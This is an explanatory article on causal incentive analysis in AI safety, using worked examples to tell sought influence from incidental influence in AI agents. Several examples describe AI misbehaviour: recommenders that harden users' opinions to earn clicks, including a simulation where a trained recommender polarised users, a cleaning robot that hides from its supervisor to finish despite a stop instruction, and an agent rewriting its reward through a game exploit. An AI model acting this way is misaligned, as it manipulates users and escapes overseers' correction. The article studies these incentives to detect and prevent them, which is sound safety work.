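# Telling sought control from incidental control in AI agents with causal incentive definitions

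## Causal diagrams of an agent and the difference between intending and foreseeing

Causal incentive analysis is a branch of AI safety research that studies which parts of the world an AI system can gain by influencing, given its training objective. An analyst draws the system's situation as a diagram of causes and effects, then works out what the best available behaviour would depend on and what it would change. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford began this work in 2019 with two older tools, the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the influence diagram, a drawing that decision analysts had long used to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes its approach as a reversal of that practice, because it uses the diagrams to predict what a machine learning system will do.

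The method may distinguish two kinds of influence that look identical from outside. Suppose two AI assistants plan people's days, and after three months with either one, six in ten users have stopped keeping their own diary. The first assistant's developer trained it with a reward for the number of messages per month, and people without a diary send more messages. The second assistant's developer trained it with a reward for the accuracy of each plan, and that score doesn't depend on whether the user keeps a diary. Its users stop keeping one because the plans are good.

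The two assistants have the same effect on their users, but the lost diary raises only the first assistant's reward. Influence that an agent is optimized to obtain is *sought*, and influence that merely follows from what it does is *incidental*. The formal definitions differ on whether a causal path from the habit to the reward is enough to make influence sought.

### Aiming at a result and expecting it

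Philosophers and lawyers make a similar distinction for human action. A dentist who pulls a tooth knows that it will hurt, but does not pull it to cause pain. Keown (2002), in *Intended v. foreseen life-shortening*, uses this case to distinguish aiming at a consequence from being aware that it may or will occur. The philosopher Alison Hills defines an intended end as a result you choose a plan to bring about, and an intended means as anything you bring about in order to reach that end. A consequence that you expect, but did not choose the plan for, is merely foreseen. For the dentist, the end is a healthy mouth, the means is removing the tooth, and the pain is foreseen.

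A person can also intend a result without foreseeing it. As Keown notes, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win without foreseeing a win. We therefore cannot tell whether a person intended a result just from how likely they thought it was.

Many ethical and legal judgments depend on whether a person intended a harm or only foresaw it. A doctor may give a dying patient morphine to relieve pain while expecting it to shorten the patient's life, or may give the same dose in order to shorten it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists this pair among the standard illustrations of the doctrine, which sometimes permits a harm as a side effect when it would forbid the same harm as a means. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar contrast in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), which upheld New York's ban on assisting suicide. The Court reasoned that painkillers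 may hasten death, but the physician's purpose is only to ease pain.

The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan reports the conventional view that a person intends a result if it is why they acted. Some philosophers deny that the difference between intending and foreseeing a result ever matters morally, and the law sometimes counts a nearly certain result as intended even if nobody wanted it, which is called oblique intention.

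This is awkward to apply to software, because "why the person acted" refers to a person's reasons, and there is no agreement on whether an AI system has reasons. Yet Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, point out that manipulation, deception, legal responsibility and blame all depend on some idea of intention. They observe that careful researchers use wordings such as a system that "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive", but that nobody has made clear precisely what this means. The causal approach tries to define it in terms of the objective and the environment, which an analyst can write down in full.

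### A lecture as a causal model

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains the tools using the example of a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects test scores indirectly, by changing how many students attend, and directly, for instance because students can revise from a recording.

Some made-up numbers help. Take a class of 100 students. If the lecture is not online, 80 attend. Putting it online keeps 30 of them away, and in a week with flu another 20 stay in bed. Flu strikes with probability one half. The average test score is 40 points, plus half a point for each student who attends, plus 10 points if there is a recording. Write *D* = 1 for online and *D* = 0 for not online, *F* = 1 for a flu week and *F* = 0 for a healthy one, *A* for attendance and *U* for the average score:

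*A* = 80 − 30*D* − 20*F*

*U* = 40 + 0.5*A* + 10*D*

Adding a value or rule for *D* makes this a *structural causal model*, which has four parts: background variables whose causes the model leaves out (here, flu); variables it explains (the decision, attendance and score); a function for each explained variable that computes its value from its direct causes; and a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so once it is settled whether this is a flu week, the functions determine every other value.

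An *intervention* forces a variable to take a value by replacing its function with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged. This differs from observing the variable. If the lecture is not online and 60 students turn up, there must be flu, because a healthy week would have brought 80. But if the department turns students away or brings more in until exactly 60 are there, the number is not evidence about flu, whose probability stays at one half. A subscript marks the result of an intervention, so *A*<sub>online</sub> is the attendance if the lecture were put online, which is 50 in a healthy week and 30 in a flu week.

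### Decisions, utilities and policies

The lecturer's problem needs two further kinds of variable. A *decision* node is a variable whose function somebody has yet to choose. A *utility* node holds what the decision-maker is trying to maximize, in this case the average score. A graph with these nodes, and with arrows from causes to effects, is a *causal influence diagram* (CID). The lecturer's diagram has an arrow from the decision to attendance, one from attendance to the score, and one directly from the decision to the score. Unlike the other arrows, an arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. No arrow runs from flu to the decision, because the lecturer cannot know in advance who will be ill.

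A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point forward. One runs from the decision through attendance to the score. Another runs from flu through attendance to the score, but none runs from the decision to flu. The lecturer can therefore raise or lower scores through attendance but not through flu, even though a healthier class would help.

The diagram shows only the arrows. Adding the functions and probabilities turns it into a *structural causal influence model* (SCIM, pronounced "skim"), which specifies everything except the decision's function. A *policy* supplies that function by giving a decision for each thing the decision-maker may observe. If the lecturer knew beforehand whether the class was mostly graduate students, there would be four policies without randomness, because either of two decisions could follow each of the two possible observations. In the simple version, the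 lecturer observes nothing and can always put the lecture online, never do so, or choose at random.

An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected utility. Leaving the lecture offline gives an average of 75 points, putting it online gives 70, and deciding by a fair coin flip gives 72.5, so the optimal policy is to leave it offline. If the recording were worth 20 points instead of 10, putting the lecture online would give 80, making it optimal. The diagram would be the same in both cases, so the arrows alone don't determine what an optimal agent does.

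A SCIM can also describe a decision-maker's beliefs. Ward and colleagues treat this as the standard reading for questions of intention, while a model of the real environment suits an observer who infers intentions from behaviour. A lecturer who wrongly believed that the recording was worth 20 points would put the lecture online and lose 5 points. This loss would appear in a model of the real environment but not in a model of the lecturer's beliefs.

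### One effect at a time: the nested counterfactual

The lecturer's decision affects the score along two routes, so the difference between 75 and 70 combines both effects. To find out how much of the difference comes through attendance, an analyst needs to set attendance to what it would be if the lecture were online, while keeping everything else as it is for an offline lecture. The resulting score is a *nested counterfactual*, the answer to a what-if question that contains another what-if question.

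For a healthy week, we first work out what attendance would be if the lecture were online, which is 50. We carry only that number back to the actual situation, where the lecture is not online and there is no recording to revise from, and set attendance to 50 by intervention. The score is 40 + 25 = 65. We then do the same for a flu week, with flu present in both halves of the calculation, and average the two scores.

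| | Healthy week | Flu week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance, lecture not online | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Attendance, lecture online | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Score, lecture not online | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Score, lecture online | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Score, lecture not online but attendance as if it were | 65 | 55 | 60 |

The bottom row is the nested counterfactual, written as *U* with the subscript *A*<sub>online</sub>. It is the score under an intervention that sets attendance to the value it would take under another intervention, going online. Compared with the actual score of 75, it shows that going online would lower the score by 15 points through attendance. The recording would raise it by 10, leaving an overall loss of 5.

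In an introductory post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer another way to picture this, in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy acts only through the chosen variable, and the other acts through every remaining route. The nested counterfactual is what happens when the first copy changes and the second does not. If attendance did not affect scores, or the decision did not affect attendance, changing the first copy would not change the score.

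The example can also reproduce something like the dentist's position. If the recording is again worth 20 points, the optimal policy is to go online, for an average score of 80. The lecturer can foresee that attendance will fall by 30 students. If attendance is set to what it would have been offline, with the recording kept, the average score rises to 95. The drop in attendance therefore lowers the average score by 15 points, which the lecturer accepts for the sake of the recording, much as the dentist accepts the pain. In the earlier version, where staying offline was best, the decision's effect on attendance raised the score by 15 points. The nested counterfactual differs from the actual score by 15 points in both versions, so only the direction of the difference shows whether the effect on attendance helps or hurts.

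A drawback of this precision is that a nested counterfactual combines two situations that can never both occur, because the same lecture cannot be both online and offline for the same students in the same week. Suppose attendance in another class is 50 percent whether or not the lecture is online. The same students may attend in both cases, or the recording may swap the halves, so that everyone who would have come stays home and everyone else attends. An experiment that compares attendance rates cannot distinguish these two accounts. Yet a student who attended the offline lecture would also have attended the online one on the first account, and would have stayed home on the second. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, acknowledges that quantities spanning two such worlds have been criticized because estimating them requires assumptions that no experiment could test.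 The difficulty is serious when one of the variables is a person's opinion, but mild in a simulator, where the programmer wrote the functions and can rerun the same random seed.

### Incentives without looking inside

In this literature, an incentive is a property of an objective in an environment. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot, human or automatic, who has an incentive to move to a safe altitude. We can establish this without inspecting the pilot's brain or the autopilot's code, as long as we know the goal, the causal facts of flight, and that the pilot is competent enough to do what serves the goal. The environment matters as much as the goal, since safe altitudes differ between helicopters and aeroplanes. Similarly, the two diary assistants could run identical software and still have different incentives because their rewards differ.

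Carey suggests that the concepts may suit AI systems better than people, because developers train AI systems on objectives they can write as formulas, while human motives only loosely resemble formulas. The assumption of competence is still a limitation, because a trained system may fall short of the optimum and behave in ways the incentives don't predict.

Even when the system is optimal, analyzing its objective and environment may not be enough to predict which policy training will produce. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama, each with probability one half. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive, and it receives a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The user watches anything that matches the preference and anything addictive. Always matching the preference and always showing addictive content both give an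 expected utility of 1, so both policies are optimal. Everitt and colleagues therefore base their incentive concepts on what holds under every optimal policy. Telling the helpful recommender from the addictive one requires observing what it shows.

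## A recommender that shifts its users' opinions: the instrumental control incentive

Many social media sites use a recommender, a program that chooses which posts each user sees, and train it to get as many clicks as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Carey and colleagues, warns that such a program "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable", which makes it easier to find posts you will click on. But a recommender could also change opinions as a by-product, without affecting its clicks. The *instrumental control incentive* (ICI) is a formal condition meant to distinguish these two cases.

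### Variables an agent would control if it could

The ICI grew out of a broader idea. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, defined an *intervention incentive*. An agent has one on a variable if controlling that variable, on top of making its ordinary decision, would raise the best expected utility it can reach. To check, an analyst works out the best the agent can do by choosing a policy π, and then the best it could do by choosing both π and a new function *g* for the variable *X*:

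max<sub>π, *g*</sub> E[*U*<sub>*g*</sub>] > max<sub>π</sub> E[*U*]

The difference between the two sides is the *value of control* of *X*, which decision analysts have studied since the 1980s. An intervention incentive is a positive value of control.

Suppose a recommender's best policy gets 7 clicks per user on a dry day and 9 on a wet day, when people stay indoors, and half of all days are wet. The average is 8 clicks. If the recommender could make every day wet, the average would be 9, so the weather has a value of control of 1 click. The recommender therefore has an intervention incentive on the weather, even though its choice of posts cannot affect it. Carey and colleagues raise the same objection with a chess program. The program would win at once if its opponent resigned, so it has an intervention incentive on the resignation in every game, including those where none of its moves could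 make the opponent resign.

The definition also covers variables that matter only because they inform the decision. In the main example of the 2019 paper, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat, using a step count from a fitness tracker. Better firmware would make the step count more accurate and the advice more useful, so the system has an intervention incentive on the firmware, even though it can only recommend a number of calories.

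Everitt and colleagues were aware of this in 2019 and compared such cases to wishing that gravity were weaker. They kept track of them anyway because a diagram only approximates the world. For example, the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, and a game-playing agent could in principle use this to rewrite its own reward, a route that its designers would not have included in the diagram. The intervention incentive therefore remains useful as a list of things to protect, but it is a poor guide to what an agent will do with the options it has.

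### Requiring ability as well as use

Carey and colleagues, and later Everitt and colleagues, narrowed the idea to variables that the agent's decision can affect and that also affect its utility. Carey and colleagues called their version a control incentive. *X*<sub>*d*</sub> is the value *X* would take if the agent made decision *d*. If the agent has no influence on *X*, then *X*<sub>*d*</sub> equals *X* for every *d*. The nested counterfactual from the lecture example combines the agent's ability to affect *X* with the effect of *X* on its utility.

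A *decision context*, written *o*, is one particular set of values for the things the agent observes. There is an ICI on *X* if, for every optimal policy π, there is some context *o* that can actually occur, and some alternative decision *d*, such that

E<sub>π</sub>[*U*<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub> | *o*] ≠ E<sub>π</sub>[*U* | *o*]

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the optimal policy in that context. The left-hand side is the expected utility if *X* alone took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen *d*. An ICI is present when the two differ. In the picture with two copies of the decision, changing the copy that acts only through *X* would then change the expected utility.

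This is the 2020 wording, in which the condition has to hold in only one context. The 2021 wording states the condition for one context at a time, and the two agree when the agent observes nothing. Both papers deal with a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a longer task.

### Counting clicks

In this example, a recommender observes nothing and chooses between neutral and polarising posts. Neutral posts get 5 clicks per user and don't change opinions. Polarising posts get only 4 because some people dislike them, but they also harden users' opinions, and a user with hardened opinions clicks 3 more times whichever posts are shown. Showing polarising posts therefore yields 4 + 3 = 7 clicks per user, compared with 5 for neutral posts, so it is the optimal policy.

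To test for an ICI on opinions, we keep the polarising posts but give users the opinions they would have had after neutral posts. The total falls from 7 clicks to 4 because the 3 extra clicks disappear, so there is an ICI. Neutral posts get 5 clicks, so polarising posts would not be worth showing if they did not harden opinions.

Suppose instead that polarising posts earn 6 clicks themselves, perhaps because people enjoy arguing, and that hardened opinions add none. The optimal policy is still to show polarising posts, with 6 clicks against 5, and it hardens just as many opinions as before. But if we again give users the opinions they would have had after neutral posts, the recommender still gets 6 clicks, so there is no ICI on opinions. A survey of users would show the same shift in both cases, but the definition correctly distinguishes them.

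The results are less intuitive with other numbers. In each row of the table, neutral posts earn 5 clicks and only polarising posts harden opinions. The fourth column gives the clicks the best policy's posts would earn if users held the opinions they would have after seeing the other kind of post instead.

| Polarising posts earn | Hardened opinions add | Best policy | Clicks with the other opinions | ICI on opinions? |
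|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Polarising, 7 clicks | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | 0 | Polarising, 6 clicks | 6 | No |
| 6 | 3 | Polarising, 9 clicks | 6 | Yes |
| 7 | −1 | Polarising, 6 clicks | 7 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | Neutral, 5 clicks | 8 | Yes |

When polarising posts earn 6 clicks and hardened opinions add 3, the recommender gains clicks from the hardening but would have shown the same posts without it, because 6 is already more than the 5 clicks the alternative earns. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) whether or not the influence changes its choice. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier notion of intention, by the psychologist Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, is more refined in this respect, since it includes only the variables that determine what the optimal policy does.

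When hardened opinions lose the recommender a click, it would do better if it could show polarising posts without hardening anyone's opinions. This resembles the dentist's position, and few people would say the recommender is seeking hardened opinions. There is still an ICI, because the definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, in either direction.

In the last row, the optimal recommender leaves opinions alone. Hardening them would gain it 3 clicks but lose it 4, because it would have to switch to posts that people dislike. An ICI can therefore be present on a variable that the agent never changes, if changing it would lose more than it gains. A developer may still want to know about such an incentive, since hardening opinions could become worthwhile if people disliked polarising posts slightly less.

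So the ICI seems to be a good test for the kind of incidental influence that makes no difference to the objective. It is less good as a definition of sought influence, because it roughly identifies cases where the agent can affect opinions and the effect matters to its score, rather than cases where the agent changes opinions in order to raise its score.

An ICI can also exist without an intervention incentive. Suppose neutral and polarising posts each earn 4 clicks, and hardened opinions add 3. The recommender gets 7 clicks by showing polarising posts, and direct control over opinions could not increase that total, so the value of control is zero. There is still an ICI, because the total would fall to 4 if opinions stayed soft. Everitt and colleagues note in their introductory post that giving an agent full control of a variable would not test for an ICI, since it would only measure the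 value of control.

### The natural indirect effect

The ICI uses a comparison that statisticians already called the *natural indirect effect*. If a drug acts on a disease partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways, its natural indirect effect through blood pressure is the first part. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced the idea, and Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, extended it to models in which effects don't simply add up. Everitt and colleagues describe an ICI as a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility, through *X*, that is present under all optimal policies.

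*On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) gives formulas that split a total effect into an indirect part and a direct part. For the recommender whose polarising posts earn 4 clicks, with 3 more from hardened opinions, switching from neutral to polarising posts has:

- a total effect of 7 − 5 = 2 clicks
- an indirect effect through opinions of 7 − 4 = 3 clicks
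- a direct effect of 4 − 5 = −1 click

The total is small because the two parts have opposite signs. An experimenter who showed each kind of post to half the users and counted clicks would find a gain of 2, but could not tell from this number that opinions contributed 3.

The size of an indirect effect can depend on which posts the analyst holds fixed. Pearl's formula, as restated in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper with the same main title, keeps the action at a baseline value while the variable in between changes. For an ICI, the baseline is the optimal decision. Suppose hardened opinions add 3 clicks to polarising posts but none to neutral ones, because only polarising posts give people something to be angry about. The indirect effect is then 3 clicks if we hold the posts at polarising and zero if we hold them at neutral. Polarising posts are optimal, with 7 clicks against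 5, so they are the baseline and there is an ICI.

This also shows why the definition refers to every optimal policy. If polarising posts earned only 2 clicks before hardening, each kind of post would bring in 5, and both policies would be optimal. An agent could then get the best possible score by showing neutral posts, and users' opinions would make no difference to that agent. There would be no ICI, because an ICI has to hold under every optimal policy. If polarising posts earned 2.1 clicks instead, neutral posts would no longer be optimal and the ICI would return. A tiny change in the numbers can therefore create or remove an ICI, although a recommender in training might well learn to polarise in either case.

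### What the arrows can rule out

The calculations so far require the functions, but a developer may know only which variables affect which. Everitt and colleagues give a graphical criterion, which needs only the diagram. A diagram *admits* an ICI on *X* if at least one set of functions and probabilities that fits its arrows would produce one. They prove that this happens exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node, or to *X* itself if *X* is a utility node.

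In the recommender's diagram, arrows run from posts to opinions, from opinions to clicks, and directly from posts to clicks. The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinions and, trivially, on clicks. It may also include the opinions that users held before they saw any posts. These earlier opinions affect later opinions and therefore clicks, so they can have a value of control. But they cannot have an ICI, because no arrow runs to them from posts.

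The criterion is *sound*, meaning that there is never an ICI on a variable without such a path. If the path is missing, then either no directed path runs from the decision to *X* or none runs from *X* to utility, because joining two such paths would give the missing one. If the decision cannot reach *X*, then *X* has the same value under every decision, and setting it to *X*<sub>*d*</sub> changes nothing. If *X* cannot reach utility, then setting *X* to any value leaves utility unchanged. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal.

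The criterion is also *complete*, which means that no test that uses only the arrows could be stricter. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues construct a model with an ICI for any diagram that has the path. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is always 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If *X* is instead set to the value it would have if the decision were 0, every later variable on the path copies that 0 and utility falls to 0. Because this changes the utility, there is an ICI on *X*.

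The proof needs only one such artificial model, so the criterion can rule out an ICI but cannot confirm one. If the path is missing, there is no ICI whatever the functions are, and the developer does not have to measure anything. When the path is present, whether an ICI exists depends on the functions. For example, if an analyst draws an arrow from opinions to clicks as a precaution, the diagram admits an ICI even if hardened opinions in fact add no clicks.

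Sometimes the arrow is correct and there is still no ICI. Suppose that polarising posts earn 6 clicks, and that hardened opinions add 3 clicks for half of the users and remove 3 for the other half, who leave early in disgust. A recommender that cannot tell the two groups apart gets an average of 6 clicks from polarising posts whether or not opinions harden, so there is no ICI, even though hardening changes every user's clicks.

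Suppose the recommender can now see which group each user belongs to. It will show polarising posts to the first group, for 9 clicks, and neutral posts to the second, for 5. If opinions in the first group stayed soft, the 9 clicks would fall to 6, so the recommender has an ICI again. The diagram admitted an ICI both before and after this change. The only change was that the recommender received more information, which many companies would regard as a routine improvement.

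The criterion also does not measure the strength of the incentive. Hardened opinions produce an ICI whether they add a hundredth of a click or 3 clicks, and the diagram is the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues list this among the limitations of their results. An analyst who knows the functions can use the difference between the two expected utilities as a natural measure of size, but the introductory post leaves how to quantify an agent's degree of influence to future work.

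A more basic limitation is that the arrows must be right, and data may not be enough to check them. Suppose that in two recommenders, neutral posts bring 5 clicks and soft opinions, while polarising posts bring 7 clicks and hardened opinions. In the first, 4 of the 7 clicks come directly from the polarising posts and 3 from the hardened opinions. In the second, all 7 come directly from the posts. The company's logs would be identical under any policy, yet only the first recommender has an ICI on opinions. Everitt and colleagues show this with two diagrams that fit the same data but differ by one arrow. To tell the two recommenders apart, someone would have to change users' opinions without changing the posts, or know from another source why people click.

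Everitt and colleagues reply that developers can often tell the causal structure from their own design. This is convincing for the reward, since the developer decides what goes into it. If the reward is a count of clicks, other variables can affect it only through clicks. The reply is less convincing for the link between opinions and clicks, which depends on how people behave.

Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an ICI on a variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose that polarising posts earn 4 clicks for their content and 2 more because they make people angry. The anger also hardens opinions, which have no effect on clicks. There is no ICI on opinions, but there is one on anger, because without the anger total clicks would fall from 6 to 4, and every post that makes users angry also hardens their opinions.

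## A grade predictor: what response incentives add

While an instrumental control incentive (ICI) concerns what an agent's decision changes, a *response incentive* concerns what changes the decision. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades and wants accurate predictions without treating people differently because of their race or gender. The predictor cannot change anyone's race, so there is no ICI on race, but race may still change the prediction, even if the predictor never observes it.

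### Variables that move a decision

A policy *responds* to a variable *X* if forcing *X* to take some value would change the decision in at least one possible case. Write *D*(ε) for the decision when the background variables have the values ε, and *D*<sub>*x*</sub>(ε) for the decision in the same case after an intervention sets *X* to *x*. The policy responds to *X* if, for some *x* and some ε,

*D*<sub>*x*</sub>(ε) ≠ *D*(ε)

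There is a response incentive on *X* if every optimal policy responds to *X*.

The intervention comes after the policy is fixed. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast and seeing whether his newspaper has arrived. A change in the weather changes the forecast, which changes what he does, so he has a response incentive on both. He has none on the newspaper, which doesn't help him decide about watering, or on the groundwater level, which he can't know. A response incentive therefore requires both access to information and a use for it.

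In the university's diagram, race affects which high school an applicant attended, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. The predictor observes the applicant's school and gender. In this example, gender has no effect on education or grades.

Suppose half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and there are two schools. The better-funded school took 80 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. Its pupils average 70 points at university, and pupils from the other school average 60. If the university scores the predictor by its squared error, the best prediction for each applicant is the average for people with the same observed features. The optimal policy therefore predicts 70 for applicants from the better-funded school and 60 for applicants from the other, regardless of gender.

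Changing an applicant's race can change their predicted grade. The two groups' attendance rates differ by 50 percentage points, so at least half of the applicants would have gone to a different school if their race had been different, and their predictions would have moved by 10 points. There is therefore a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though the predictor observes gender and not race.

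### Finding the useless observations

A developer who knows only the arrows can reach a similar result by deleting every arrow that brings the predictor useless information. The tool for this is *d-separation*, a rule for working out from a diagram whether one variable can carry information about another, given what we already know. We trace each path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check every variable along the way:

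- If the arrows run straight through a variable, or both lead out of it, the path is blocked when we know that variable's value.
- If both arrows point into a variable, the path is blocked unless we know its value or the value of something it affects.

The lecture example shows why arrows that meet need a separate rule. Knowing whether the lecture is online gives us no information about flu unless we also know the attendance, which both affect.

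An observation is *requisite* if at least one path from it to the utility remains open when we know the decision and all the other observations. The school is requisite because a path runs from it through education and the actual grade to accuracy, and the predictor observes neither education nor the actual grade. Gender is not requisite because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked. The first runs through the predicted grade, which we know. The second runs from gender to the predicted grade, back along the arrow from the school, and then through education and the actual grade to accuracy. Knowing the predicted grade opens this path where the two arrows meet, but knowing the school blocks it.

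We now delete the arrow from gender to the prediction, which leaves the path from race through school to the prediction intact. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits a response incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path from that variable to the decision remains after this deletion. If no path remains, there is always an optimal policy that ignores the useless observations, so changing the variable cannot affect its decision. If a path remains, they construct functions for which every optimal policy must use the information carried along that path.

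As with the ICI, this graphical criterion can rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one. If pupils from both schools averaged 65 points, the diagram could stay the same, but the predictor would have no response incentive on race.

### Counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair towards an individual if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different demographic group. They applied this definition to predicting success in law school. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), the model used earlier grades and an entrance exam to predict first-year grades, and the sensitive attributes were race and sex.

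Formally, a policy π is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute *A* if

Pr<sub>π</sub>(*D*<sub>*a*′</sub> = *d* | *o*, *a*) = Pr<sub>π</sub>(*D* = *d* | *o*, *a*)

for every decision *d*, every pair of values *a* and *a*′, and every set of observations *o* that can occur together with *a*. To calculate the left-hand side, we first use what we know about the person to update the probabilities of the background variables, and then change the attribute.

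Suppose each applicant has a number from 1 to 100 that stands for everything except race that affects their choice of school. Applicants from group A attend the better-funded school if their number is 80 or lower, and applicants from group B if it is 30 or lower. Someone from group B who went to the other school gets a prediction of 60 and must have a number from 31 to 100. For 50 of those 70 numbers, they would have attended the better-funded school if they had belonged to group A. The probability of a prediction of 70 is therefore 5/7 on the left-hand side and zero on the right, so the policy is counterfactually unfair.

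Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that unfairness is possible only if a directed path runs from the attribute to the decision. Gender has such a path, so a badly trained predictor could discriminate by gender, but doing so would not make it more accurate.

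Carey and colleagues state the theorem the other way round, saying that without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair. Other optimal policies may still be unfair. If the university only checked whether each prediction fell in the right ten-point band, a predictor could give men 64 and women 63 without losing any accuracy. That policy would be optimal and unfair, and training might well produce it.

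Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the response incentive on race by not giving the predictor access to each student's school. With the numbers above, it would then predict 65.5 for everyone. Its predictions would be less accurate. If grades within each school have a standard deviation of 5 points, the typical error would rise from 5 points to about 7.

The redesign also makes race useful to the predictor. Race adds nothing while the predictor observes the school, but without the school it would help, because group A averages 68 and group B averages 63. If the university later added an input that correlated with race, such as a postcode, the predictor would use it and the unfairness could return. Everitt and colleagues recommend checking for this by calculating the *value of information*, which is how much the best attainable utility would rise if the agent could observe a variable before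 deciding.

Some critics think counterfactual fairness is too strict. Carey and colleagues discuss a system that estimates the risk of a car accident from a person's address. Race influences the address, but one might argue that the address is still reasonable to use. The definition of a response incentive has no exception for such cases, because every path from race to the decision counts. Carey reports that later work has provided a criterion for incentives along selected paths.

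### When a response is wanted

Developers usually want an AI system to respond to instructions. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, and Carey includes responding to shutdown instructions among the conditions for safe shutdown.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 5 points for finishing a room and nothing for stopping. It will finish the room whether or not anyone tells it to stop, so it has no response incentive on the instruction. If the developer deducts 8 points for carrying on after an instruction to stop, carrying on then earns −3, so the optimal policy is to stop when told, and the robot has a response incentive on the instruction.

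But suppose the robot can also move out of its supervisor's sight, which loses it 2 points but avoids the deduction. After an instruction to stop, the robot earns 3 points by hiding and finishing the room, more than it would earn by stopping. Without an instruction, it does better to stay in view and earn 5. Every optimal policy still responds to the instruction, but it does so by hiding. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their introductory post that the graphical analysis shows only whether an agent may have an incentive to respond, and they leave when it responds appropriately to further work.

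### Steering an opinion in two steps

A response incentive may also help detect sought influence when an agent acts more than once. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that someone who intends a result tracks whether they are achieving it and adjusts what they do. If an agent responds to the variable it is influencing, that could be a sign that it is doing the same.

Suppose a recommender shows a user two posts, and observes after the first whether the user's opinions have hardened. A neutral post earns 2 clicks and a polarising post earns 1. Each polarising post has a 50% chance of hardening soft opinions, and hardened opinions stay hard. Users who end up with hardened opinions click 4 more times later. The table gives the expected clicks from the second post onwards.

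| Opinion after the first post | Second post neutral | Second post polarising |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 2 | 3 |
| Hardened | 6 | 5 |

If opinions are still soft, the best second post is polarising, and if they have hardened, it is neutral. A polarising first post then earns 1 click plus the average of 3 and 6, which is 5.5 in total, and a neutral first post earns 2 + 3 = 5. So the optimal policy is to polarise, check whether opinions have hardened, and polarise again only if they haven't.

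The definitions cover a single decision, so we examine one post at a time and hold the rule for the other fixed. This is one of several ways to extend the definitions. At the first post, there is an ICI on opinions because the total would fall from 5.5 clicks to 4 if opinions stayed soft. At the second, there is a response incentive on opinions. Together, the two incentives look like steering towards a target.

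With different numbers, a polarising first post earns 3 clicks and a neutral one earns 2, and the polarising post again hardens the opinions of half the users. The session ends after the second post, which earns 5 clicks if it suits the user's opinions (polarising for hardened, neutral for soft) and 3 if it doesn't. The optimal policy is to start with a polarising post and then choose whichever post suits the user, for a total of 8 clicks.

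This recommender hardens half of its users' opinions and responds to the result. But if those opinions had stayed soft, it would have shown these users a neutral second post and still got 8 clicks. It therefore has no ICI on opinions, and the hardening is incidental. So a response incentive alone cannot show whether influence is sought or incidental. Influence can also be sought without a response incentive. A recommender that observes nothing cannot respond to opinions, but it may still show polarising posts only because hardened opinions lead to more clicks.

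An agent can have both incentives without steering. If suitable posts earned 6 clicks instead of 5 from users with hardened opinions, the second recommender would have an ICI as well. But it would show the same first post even if that post hardened nobody's opinions, and it wouldn't try again to harden opinions that stayed soft. The first recommender's second post, by contrast, pushes opinions towards the state that earns more clicks.

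Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a longer version of this pattern in a simulation. They trained a recommender with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The recommender made 30 recommendations per user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Posts from the opposing side made simulated users more likely to click on posts from their own side. A strongly left-wing user at first clicked on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of right-wing ones.

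With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, and the resulting clicks revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mainly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists the posts they already preferred.

A harmless recommender would also show different posts to people with different opinions, so the response to a user's leaning is weak evidence. The behaviour in the second quarter is much stronger evidence, because the recommender chose posts with a poor chance of a click over posts with a good one, which increases total clicks only if it raises clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so we can learn little about real users from the result, but a standard training method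 can find such a policy. A cruder policy, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful source, earned similar rewards, but repeated training runs kept producing the policy that polarised users.

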